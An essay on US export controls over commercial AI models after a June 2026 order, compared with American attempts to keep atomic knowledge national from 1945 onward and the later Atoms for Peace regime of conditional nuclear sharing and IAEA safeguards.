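# Export controls on advanced AI models and whether one country should control a dual-use technology

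## What an export control is, and how one could reach an AI model

An export control is a law that requires government permission before anyone transfers a listed item, or knowledge of it, to foreigners. States apply these laws to weapons and to dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. In June 2026 the United States applied an export control to commercial AI models for the first time. The disputes that followed are about how a state can control who uses a model, and whether any one state should have that power.

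Suppose a hospital in Portugal uses an American AI model to sort referrals, draft discharge letters and check prescriptions. The hospital has no copy of the model and reaches it through servers that an American company controls. If the US Commerce Department orders the company to stop serving foreigners, the hospital loses the service, and neither it nor the Portuguese government has a say. A real order of this kind led Anthropic, a developer in San Francisco, to withdraw its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every customer on 12 June 2026, because it could not separate foreign users from American ones. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, notes that there was no warning or transition period. The US government lifted the ban only after several weeks.

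### From the list to the licence

According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) defines a dual-use item as one that has civilian applications and also applications in war, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) gives most computers, software, machine tools and telecommunications equipment as examples, and adds that purely commercial items fall under the same regulations. A general AI model easily fits the definition, because the skill of finding flaws in a program is useful both for repairing them and for breaking in.

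In the United States, the Treasury Department runs sanctions, the State Department controls arms exports, and the Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use items through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Exporters work through these regulations in a fixed order.

An exporter first has to establish whether the US regulations cover an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies them to everything inside the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is. A covered item does not necessarily need a licence. That depends on its destination and its entry in the Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical characteristics. A machine that can go to Canada without a licence may need one for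 China. Most covered items that are not on the list can be exported without a licence.

An unlisted item can still need a licence because of who will use it or what they will use it for. BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for specific transactions, without publishing a rule. Officials had used these "is-informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), and the June 2026 order took the same form.

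An exporter who needs a licence first checks whether a standing exception covers the sale and, if none does, applies for one. Officials then review the application under a policy that may favour approval, favour refusal or allow the sale on certain conditions. For example, a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) rule on chips for China requires that production for China not take foundry capacity away from American customers, that the recipient have adequate security procedures, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chip's performance.

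The website PolicyRisk puts the civil penalty for breaking export controls in 2026 at about $377,700 per violation, and the maximum criminal penalty for a wilful violation at $1 million and 20 years in prison. If every query from a foreign user counted as a violation, a popular service could run up ruinous fines in an afternoon, which gives a company a strong reason to shut off access before arguing its case.

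### Reach beyond the border

An export can happen without anything crossing a border. Disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as a shipment to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's guide *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways this can happen. The rule does not apply to disclosures to American citizens or lawful permanent residents. It covers technology and source code, the human-readable text of a program, but not object code, the version that a machine executes.

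The regulations also apply to items abroad, and obeying the law of one's own country is no defence for breaking them. A Portuguese firm that sends an American item on to Brazil makes a "reexport", and needs a licence if one is required for that item and destination. Foreign goods with controlled American parts fall under the rules once those parts exceed a set share of the goods' value, generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for the few most restricted destinations. For some items, any amount is enough. A foreign product with no American parts may also be covered if its maker used certain American technology or a plant built with it.

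In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended this last principle to AI. Under the new provision, the weights of certain very large models (the numbers a model learns in training) came under American jurisdiction if a data centre abroad had produced them on controlled chips. So a European company could train a model in Europe and still need permission from Washington to send it anywhere. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The provision was still in BIS's published regulations in August 2026, although the rule is often described as rescinded.

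Most governments have no rule this specific. Many base their national control lists on standards that groups of states agreed on without AI models in mind. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that how these standards apply to models is open to interpretation, and that many states are unsure how to apply them at home. The difficulty lies in the wording. Unless a list names a program outright, it controls software only if it is "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, and technology only if it is "required" for that item's controlled performance. A model trained to guide a particular missile would meet such a test, but a model that writes hospital discharge letters and could also help with missile software is much harder to classify.

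### Four ways for a model to reach a foreigner

What an export control can do depends on whether the company hands over the model's weights or only lets customers use the model remotely. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model themselves. A customer who only sends it questions doesn't get a copy, and so can't use the model once the connection closes.

**The company copies the weights to a foreign server.** A foreign holder then has the whole model and can run it, retrain it and copy it. BIS can stop the transfer beforehand if a licence is necessary. Afterwards it can threaten penalties, but the holder controls whether the model runs, and a hospital whose own health ministry had a copy could keep using it. (If the American company owns the foreign server, the company keeps that control.) Such a transfer has always counted as an export in the ordinary sense,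 because technology or software leaves the country. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export-control law because they are the technology itself. The regulations exempt unclassified files under end-to-end encryption, so long as nobody deliberately stores them in a country under an American arms embargo. But a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the exemption helps with storage more than with use.

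Even if the transfer is an export, it may not need a licence. The Commerce Control List had no entry specifically for model weights until January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security created one for certain advanced closed models, which people can use only through the owner's service. The bureau has not enforced that entry since May 2025.

**A user abroad queries the API.** The hospital uses the model through an API, a software interface that lets one computer send requests to another. It sends a prompt and gets back an answer, but it never sees the weights, architecture or source code, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* stresses. The company can stop the service at any moment, and so can a government with power over the company.

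For years American officials did not regard this kind of remote access as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a cloud computing provider that supplying computing capacity is a service outside the regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider did not have to ask for a customer's nationality, but it needed a licence if it knew that the service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. The Bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software. A foreigner who runs a program on an American server sends data in and receives processed data back, so no software leaves the country.

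Industry came to rely on these opinions and on another from 2011, all of which were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). They fit a language model imperfectly. The 2014 opinion acknowledged that there "may be export of technology" in such a case, and a model can return something the customer never had. A payroll program returns the customer's own figures, but a model asked for working attack code might return information that the regulations control in its own right. A commentary in Just Security argues that current models can probably generate such information, and that rules written for single transfers between known parties are poorly suited to unlimited answers to anonymous users. On that view, some answers would be exports, but that does not make all access an export.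 In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would make little sense if the law already covered it. The June 2026 letter nevertheless treated access as a release of the model, and a customer has challenged that reading in court.

**A foreign employee works on the model inside the United States.** What the employee receives depends on the job. An accountant who only asks the model questions receives the same thing as the hospital. An engineer on the training team may handle the weights and source code, and will also learn methods that aren't recorded in any file. The employer can cut off access to the systems and the government can require a licence, but nobody can take back what the engineer has already learned. The long-established deemed-export rule clearly covers source code. Whether it covers weights is less certain, because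 they are numbers that only a machine can use and so somewhat resemble object code, which the rule excludes. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to weights is probably still a release of technology.

Export controls on AI models can hurt the country that imposes them. Rozenshtein warns that they could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness that worries the government and, in the longer run, make it hard for American companies to employ foreign talent.

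**The company publishes the weights.** Anybody can download and run the whole of an open-weight model, including the people an export control would be most intended to exclude. The developer can decide not to publish, but once copies have spread, neither the developer nor any government can recall them. American law has been most permissive about this route. The export regulations don't cover unclassified technology or software that its owner makes available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and they list posting on the internet as one way to do so. A developer that forbade its users to share the file would have a weaker claim to this exclusion. The January 2025 rule also left open-weight models uncontrolled, along with closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

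Export controls can in principle apply to published material. The same regulations still control some published encryption software, as well as files on the internet that a machine tool can use directly to make a gun. A government could write a similar rule for model weights, but it would have to act before anyone downloaded them.

### Authority, effect and the right to decide

People arguing about the June order tend to conflate three questions: whether the state has the legal authority to impose a control, whether the control would work, and whether that state should be the one to decide.

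The authority to control exports comes from statutes and regulations, and a legislature can change it. A 2026 court ruling that the Commerce Department had no power over API access would not settle whether it had that power in 2027 if Congress passed the bill on remote access in between. ECRA already addresses part of the question of what effect controls would have. It requires regulators, when they identify an emerging technology for control, to weigh the technology's development in foreign countries, the effect of controls on its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. Cremean applied those tests to AI software before the June order and concluded that many controls on it would be ineffective.

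A ban on API access works almost perfectly against a hospital, and within hours. It works against a hostile intelligence service only to the extent that the service cannot get an equivalent model from another country, an issue specialists call foreign availability. An article in the newsletter Transformer, *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute ran a simulated cyber-attack ten times with each of two American models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Anthropic's Mythos Preview three times, too few runs to rank them. The comparison shows that a ban on one company's models leaves a rival's in place, but it doesn't measure supply from abroad. As evidence of foreign supply, the article cites two Chinese models released for anyone to use at about the time of the ban, though it acknowledges that they do not prove parity with Mythos. It concludes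 that an export control adds friction and delay. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, arguing that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI at all. If either is right, a ban falls hardest on customers who have built their work around the model, most of whom are not the people the government fears.

Even if Congress had explicitly granted the power and the control worked, patients in Portugal would still depend on officials they cannot vote out, acting on evidence they may never see. A defender of American control could reasonably reply that a model able to help criminals break into hospital networks may need to be stopped within hours, and that the government with power over the developer is best placed to do it. But being able to act quickly does not by itself give that government the right to decide for everyone else. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined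 process for any licensing of frontier models, which would make the power less arbitrary but still leave it with the United States.

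## The American attempt to keep atomic knowledge national, 1945–1953

After the Second World War, the United States tried to keep to itself how to make atomic bombs and how to draw power from the same reactions. It had built the first bombs with British help and had promised Britain a share in later work. In 1946 it stopped most of that sharing and passed a law that placed the field under government ownership and secrecy. That year it also offered to put the field under an international agency, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and Britain in October 1952.

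Atomic energy was a dual-use technology from the start. A bomb needs fissile material, in practice plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope 235. A reactor running on natural uranium produces heat that can drive a power station and also turns some of the uranium into plutonium. A government that builds such a reactor for electricity has therefore also built a large part of a bomb programme.

### Two promises to Britain

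Britain had done much of the early research on the atomic bomb, and the United States had the money and space for the plants. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to a joint effort because duplicating large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would be an "improvident use of war resources". Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it on anyone else or telling a third country about it. Scientists working on the same part of the project would share all their information about it. The two governments would exchange information about designing and running large plants only if a joint body, the Combined Policy Committee, approved it case by case. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain would have after the war.

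A year later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat until both sides chose to end it. ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project.) They also rejected a suggestion that they tell the world about the bomb so that it could be brought under international control, and called for enquiries into Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had urged both men to be open about the bomb.

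Neither paper was a treaty. Two men had signed each in secret, and the members of Congress who wrote the 1946 atomic law did not know that the papers existed. After Roosevelt's death, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of the Hyde Park paper, so Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask London for a copy. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill told him that an Air Ministry unit had photographed the paper and that a trusted officer had flown the photograph out. Britain published the Quebec text only in 1954, according to the UK Parliament's treaty record, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

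In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a third paper, which called for "full and effective cooperation". Within months Truman and Attlee disagreed about what the phrase meant. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later State Department summary by Arneson, describes the dispute. Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and it wanted American help. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its work at home during the war and was now entitled to the results. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily on uranium ore, which benefited them, but much less on information, which would benefit Britain. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him he was promising designs for a plutonium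 plant.

American officials also did not want plutonium plants in a country as exposed to attack as Britain would be in another war. A new agreement might have to be registered with the United Nations, and they feared that the publicity would damage the talks on international control about to begin there.

### An agency that would own the dangerous steps

The American proposal for those talks began with five consultants to the State Department, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) started from the premise that the American monopoly could not last, whatever the United States did, because competent scientists everywhere already knew the basic physics. The consultants wrote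 that people disagreed about how soon others would catch up but generally admitted that the position would have "changed profoundly" within five to twenty years. Historians call the document the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official whose committee had appointed the consultants.

The consultants unanimously rejected a treaty in which states would promise not to make bombs and let inspectors check, although they had started from that idea. Peaceful and military work share most of their steps, so an inspector would have to judge what a plant's owner intended to do with the product. Guarding a single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. The consultants thought that good scientists would not want such a job, and that inspectors who did no research of their own would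 fail to recognise a new process.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report's alternative was an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would itself own the dangerous activities. The report counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, which were getting the uranium, turning it into fissile material, and building the weapon. Governments and companies could keep the rest, including radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors and, with some supervision, certain power reactors. The plan depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and on rich deposits of it being few.

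Ownership by the Authority would make violations much easier to detect. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any mine opened by a country would be a violation. Other states would not have to wait to learn what the ore was for, as they would if countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes. The Authority could not defend its plants against the country in which they stood, and the consultants did not claim otherwise. They proposed spreading the plants among countries, so that if a government seized those on its own soil, its rivals would be equally well supplied.

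The plan was generous in its final terms but cautious about the transition. The United States would disclose its knowledge in stages and could keep making bombs until some later stage, which the consultants left for negotiation. The Authority's first task would be to survey and control raw materials worldwide. The consultants reassured their own government that if the plan broke down halfway, the existing plants would still be on American territory. But a Soviet reader could conclude from the same passage that foreigners would be mapping Soviet uranium while the United States was still the only country with the bomb.

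### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the plan. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, Baruch (1946) kept the Authority but proposed "managerial control or ownership" where the consultants had relied on ownership. The consultants had wanted clear warning of a violation, after which other states would act alone or together. Baruch's main addition was to fix penalties in advance and allow no veto to protect an offender. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could block enforcement by the Security Council, so in practice he was asking the Soviet Union to give up its protection against a majority friendly to the United States.

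Baruch justified the demand by saying that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months, which left little time for debate. He also said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones after a system of control was working and the penalties were in place.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, with a draft treaty that would ban atomic weapons first. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that June, signatories would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Only the United States had any stocks, so it would have disarmed before there was a system to check the other countries. In July Gromyko told a closed meeting that the Security Council, where the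 Soviet Union had a veto, could impose sanctions on violators, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, as N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported.

The French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to turn the talks to technical questions, where agreement looked more likely. The Americans responded with a memorandum that spelled out the limits on the veto even more explicitly. The Soviet delegate, Gromyko, refused the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history. At the end of December the Commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council made the vote worthless, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains.

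Baruch's insistence on the veto gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse, but the consultants' milder plan would probably have failed too. It still required Stalin to let an international body own Soviet mines and plants while he was spending heavily on his own bomb. The Soviet papers in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show him and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, following the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement was possible or desirable. The Americans would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls because, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, their armies were going home while Soviet troops remained in eastern Europe.

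### What the 1946 Act put in government hands

Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August, six weeks into the talks. It is usually called the McMahon Act, after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. An ordinary export control leaves goods with their owners, but this law gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, title to all fissile material in the United States and compensated existing owners. The Commission also owned every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time, and private firms could run such plants only as its contractors.

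The Commission could distribute fissile material for research or medical treatment, in quantities too small for a weapon, and could license industrial uses after reporting on them to Congress. Mined uranium ore could stay in private hands, but nobody could transfer or export more than trivial amounts without a licence. Inventors could not patent anything useful solely for making fissile material or atomic weapons, and had to report such inventions to the government.

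The Act controlled knowledge by subject. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except data the Commission judged safe to publish. This information was restricted from the start, whereas in most systems of secrecy an official must first decide that a document is secret. Because the definition included power generation, civilian nuclear technology fell under the same rule as the bomb.

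Passing on restricted data in order to injure the United States could bring the death penalty if a jury recommended it. Passing it on to give an advantage to "any foreign nation", a phrase that covered allies as well as enemies, could bring twenty years in prison. The Commission could not distribute fissile material to any foreign government, and Americans could not take part, even indirectly, in producing it abroad.

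A further clause prohibited exchanging information with other nations on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards against military use were in place. ("Safeguards" later came to mean the accounting and inspections used to check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons.) Such a declaration was conceivable in August 1946, but once the UN talks had failed, nobody could meet the condition, and the temporary prohibition became indefinite.

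Only a treaty approved by the Senate, or an international agreement approved by Congress after the Act passed, could override the Act. The wartime agreements from Quebec and Hyde Park were neither. The breach with Britain had begun before the Act, when Truman refused in the spring to give Attlee the plant designs, but the Act prevented him and any later president from repairing the breach without going back to Congress.

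### Britain starts again

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. The government had decided on the reactors a year earlier, and Arneson records that the announcement mentioned an "eventual industrial or military application". Attlee later explained that Britain could not put itself entirely in American hands. Some of his colleagues wanted the bomb for the standing it would give the country. The American refusal strengthened both arguments, but a British government might well have wanted its own weapon even with full access to American plants.

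Britain's share of the uranium supply gave it something to bargain with. During the war Britain and the United States had set up a joint agency to buy uranium, much of it from the Belgian Congo. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, each took half of the new supply. Britain had no plants ready to use its half, so the ore piled up while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 the Americans reopened negotiations, chiefly to get that stock and a larger share of future deliveries.

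The result, in January 1948, was an understanding known as the *modus vivendi*. The United States received most of the available ore, and Britain kept only what its current work required. The understanding also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to veto use of the bomb. In return, Britain got an exchange of information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson acknowledged that in practice the United States was more restrictive than Britain wanted, and attributed this to the 1946 Act.

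### The Soviet test and the American forecasts

The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly when it exploded its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. American aircraft detected the fallout within days, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

Most American forecasters had expected the monopoly to last longer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project, spoke of as much as twenty years, partly because he believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Acheson's committee was more cautious. In its March 1946 letter accompanying the consultants' report, it considered the possibility that an industrial country might build atomic weapons within five years, but seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could work so fast. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three and a half years after that letter, and Britain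 tested its own after six and a half.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the leading administrators of American wartime science, had made a more accurate estimate in 1944, when they warned that a country with good scientists and resources could catch up in three or four years. Both later signed the committee's letter, alongside Groves. The error persisted despite better information. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1950 and the most probable was mid-1953. It repeated those dates on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test.

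Espionage explains part of the gap. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had become a British subject, worked at Los Alamos as a member of the British mission. In 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely followed that design. The historian David Holloway has estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without such help, which would mean the spying saved roughly two years. Even with the design, Soviet engineers had to find uranium, build reactors and separate the plutonium.

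Holloway's figure is broadly consistent with what American officials believed about secrets in 1946. Barnard and colleagues thought that revealing all the theoretical knowledge might save a rival "a year or so", or no significant time at all. Fuchs supplied more than theory, so a somewhat larger gain is plausible. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the greatest secret, that a bomb would work. Within days the US government published the physicist Henry Smyth's general account of how the bomb was made.

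### Years gained and work repeated

The case for secrecy is that even a two-year delay can matter a great deal. The United States had four years in which no adversary could threaten it with atomic attack, and it used them to build up a stockpile and, in 1949, to found a military alliance in Europe. If Fuchs and the other spies had failed, it might have had six or seven such years. But this is an argument for guarding the laboratories, and the 1946 Act deserves little of the credit for the delay. Fuchs handed over the bomb design a year before Truman signed the Act, despite already strict wartime security.

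The Act may have helped in a different way, by limiting what Fuchs could pass to the Soviet Union. After the war he moved to Harwell, the British atomic research station, and went on reporting to Moscow until 1949. Anything the Americans shared with Harwell in those years might have reached him. When he confessed in January 1950, Americans who distrusted British security concluded that withholding information from Britain had also kept it from the Soviet Union, and talks on a closer partnership collapsed soon afterwards.

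But treating an ally like any other foreign country had disadvantages. The Quebec Agreement had described building the same plants twice as wasteful, yet after 1946 Britain had to build its own, with far less money and far fewer engineers than the United States. William Penney, who led the design of the British bomb, had worked at Los Alamos and could still use what he had learned there. Under the Act, the United States could withhold later improvements and the operating experience of its plants, which made the British programme slower and more expensive but did not stop it. The United States also still had to deal with Britain because it needed the ore.

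Congress loosened the restrictions slightly in October 1951. *Public Law 235* (U.S. Congress, 1951) allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to give other countries restricted data on refining uranium, reactors and producing fissile material. The commissioners had to agree unanimously that the exchange would substantially help American security. The President then had to approve it in writing on the recommendation of the National Security Council, and a congressional committee had to receive thirty days' notice. The law still prohibited any exchange on weapons design.

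Britain exploded its own plutonium bomb on 3 October 1952, in the hull of a frigate anchored off north-western Australia. The American refusal to share weapon designs had not prevented this, and it now hindered joint planning between the two allies. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 and restored the exchange of weapons information with Britain in 1958.

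## Atoms for Peace and the sharing of nuclear technology under conditions

In December 1953 the United States began to move from withholding nuclear technology to supplying it on conditions. A country that wanted a reactor or fuel had to promise to use it only for peaceful purposes, let inspectors verify this, and ask the supplier's permission before doing certain things with the used fuel. The supplier gave up some secrecy and in return gained a say in the other country's programme. Most international trade in nuclear technology still works this way.

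### The speech and the bank

President Dwight Eisenhower announced the new policy in his *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1953). He acknowledged that any American monopoly had ended several years earlier. Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union already knew how to make a bomb, and he expected the knowledge to reach other countries, possibly all of them. Civilian technology was spreading too. David Fischer, a longtime official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), notes in his history of the agency that Norway and the Netherlands, which had taken no part in the wartime bomb project, had a joint reactor running in 1951.

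Eisenhower proposed that the leading nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would keep it in a "bank", protect it from seizure, and allocate it for medicine, farming and especially electricity in countries short of power. This material would no longer be available for bombs, so the nuclear powers' stockpiles would begin to shrink.

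Eisenhower's proposal required much less of governments than the American plan of 1946. The agency would own only what governments chose to give it, and mines and plants would stay under national ownership. He presented it as an advantage that the agency could start work without a worldwide system of inspection, the issue that had caused so much suspicion in the earlier talks.

Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, objected that the plan would spread weapon-grade material around the world, because power reactors produce plutonium. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to tell Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov understood the technology better than Dulles did. When the Soviets asked how the Americans would stop the spread, the Americans could reply only that "ways could be found".

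The proposed bank of nuclear material never opened. In November 1954, while the Soviet Union was still refusing to take part, the American delegate suggested that the agency hold no material itself and only match requests with suppliers. The idea of a bank returned in July 1955, when the Soviet Union joined the talks and pledged 50 kilograms of uranium-235, diluted to below weapon grade. In 1956 the United States offered 5,000 kilograms and promised to match other countries' gifts until 1960. But many members of Congress preferred to supply countries directly, so that they could decide who received American material and keep it away from the Soviet bloc.

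There was little demand for the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had proposed. Fischer recalls in *Looking back* (1987) that by 1957 there was a glut of nuclear material, and competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had imagined. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency still has clauses on storing and guarding fissile material. Some fifty years after Eisenhower's speech, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, revived the idea to give countries such as Iran less reason to enrich their own uranium, according to the environmental group Bellona. The agency has held a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019.

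### Why the United States offered to share

Historians give several motives for the policy, including propaganda. Kenneth Osgood's *Total Cold War* (2006) treats Atoms for Peace as psychological warfare, meant to put the Soviet Union on the defensive and calm public fear of the bomb while the United States built up its arsenal. The American stockpile grew from roughly 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. But propaganda is only part of the explanation, because a campaign purely for show would not have needed a new law and dozens of agreements.

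Rivalry for influence explains more of what followed. During the 1954 debate on the new law, Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviet Union were first to bring atomic energy to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle". Both governments offered research reactors to their allies and to countries they hoped to win over. The United States signed its first agreement under the new law with Turkey in May 1955 and had agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959. The Soviet Union had 26 by 1968. It did not ask for inspections, but it required customers to promise peaceful use and return their used fuel. The fuel condition was stricter than it sounds, because customers also had to give up the plutonium in the fuel.

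American manufacturers also wanted customers abroad. Europe looked like a promising market after the Suez crisis of 1956 showed how easily a war could interrupt its oil supply. American officials also hoped that reactors would bind Europe closer to the United States. Belgium and Canada had received agreements before the speech, largely because they supplied uranium for American bombs.

By 1956 officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission worried that promoting nuclear energy would undermine their efforts to control it. They doubted that effective inspection was possible, and one task force estimated that a medium-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall, who ran the commission's international division, asked whether the United States should withdraw its offer, but concluded that doing so would embarrass Eisenhower and leave the market to suppliers who cared less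 about the spread of weapons.

The American nuclear industry still argues this way. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* warns that if the United States fails to reach an agreement with a country, it loses influence over that country's nuclear programme. The argument is good only where another supplier is ready to sell and the American conditions really restrain the buyer.

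### What a buyer had to accept

Congress replaced the McMahon Act with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The new law let private companies own reactors under licence, although the government kept title to the fuel, and it made exports possible. The current text of Section 123, published by GovInfo as *Cooperation with other nations*, prohibits most nuclear cooperation with another country until the two governments have an agreement that sets out the scope and duration of the cooperation. The partner must also guarantee that it will maintain safeguards on the material.

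Congress has since added to the conditions, and the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* (2023) lists nine. Several require the partner to get American consent before it enriches American uranium, passes it to a third country, or reprocesses the used fuel, which means dissolving it to extract the plutonium. If the partner explodes a nuclear device, the United States can demand the return of the material and equipment it supplied. These rights last as long as the material exists, so a country that burned American fuel in the 1990s may still need American consent to extract the plutonium today. In January 2019 the United States had 26 such agreements, covering 49 countries, Taiwan and the IAEA.

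A supplier could gain further control by leasing fuel instead of selling it. Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both advised the American negotiators, describe in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) how the United States leased fuel for research reactors, as in its agreement with New Zealand, but sold fuel for power stations, as in its agreement with Australia.

Conditions of this kind work better for fuel than for knowledge, because suppliers cannot attach conditions to information they have already published. A UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, held in Geneva in August 1955, drew some 1,500 delegates and more than 1,000 scientific papers. Governments competed to release secrets, and France published the technology for reprocessing used fuel. Afterwards only enrichment and bomb construction remained secret.

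The United States gave its allies easier terms. In 1957 six western European countries agreed to found the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, which had its own inspectors. From 1958 the United States accepted their checks on the material it supplied to Euratom, instead of sending American inspectors as it normally did. Critics complained that the Europeans were inspecting themselves. Euratom's checks also did not cover members' military programmes, so they did not hinder France's development of a nuclear bomb.

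Britain received the most nuclear technology from the United States. In 1958 Congress allowed the sharing of weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain, which had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before, qualified. On 3 July the two governments signed an agreement on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defence. It restored the exchange of weapon designs and let Britain buy an American reactor for its first nuclear submarine. A 1959 amendment let them trade materials too, and over the next two decades Britain sent about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium in return for enriched uranium and tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons. The rule rewarded an ally for having built the bomb without American help. France tested its own bomb in 1960 but did not receive a comparable agreement.

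### The bargaining over inspection

The IAEA began as a project of countries that could supply nuclear materials or technology. The United States, Britain, France and Canada drafted its statute in 1955 with four uranium producers: Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the talks in February 1956. That autumn, 82 countries met in New York to agree on the final text, and the statute came into force on 29 July 1957.

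The current IAEA statute requires the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy around the world and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help does not serve any military purpose. For projects under its safeguards, the agency may examine reactor designs, require operating records, and send inspectors who have access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. Bechhoefer and Stein called these inspection powers unprecedented. But member countries had to accept them only if they asked the agency for help or requested safeguards, either alone or with a trading partner.

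The countries that already had bombs were unlikely to ask for help, so their weapons plants would remain uninspected. Georgy Zarubin, the Soviet delegate, told the conference that safeguards on recipients alone would burden underdeveloped countries and violate their sovereignty. He said safeguards would be meaningful only if they also covered suppliers and accompanied a ban on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was itself a supplier with a large weapons programme.

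About half the conference debate concerned safeguards, and India's objections prompted most of that discussion. The Indian delegation, led by the physicist Homi Bhabha, wanted each agreement to specify its own safeguards, so that some could be lighter than the statute's. It also wanted to exempt natural uranium. Bhabha argued that inspecting uranium that a country had to import favoured countries with their own deposits. India also had a practical interest in this exemption, because it planned to run a new research reactor, CIRUS, on natural uranium.

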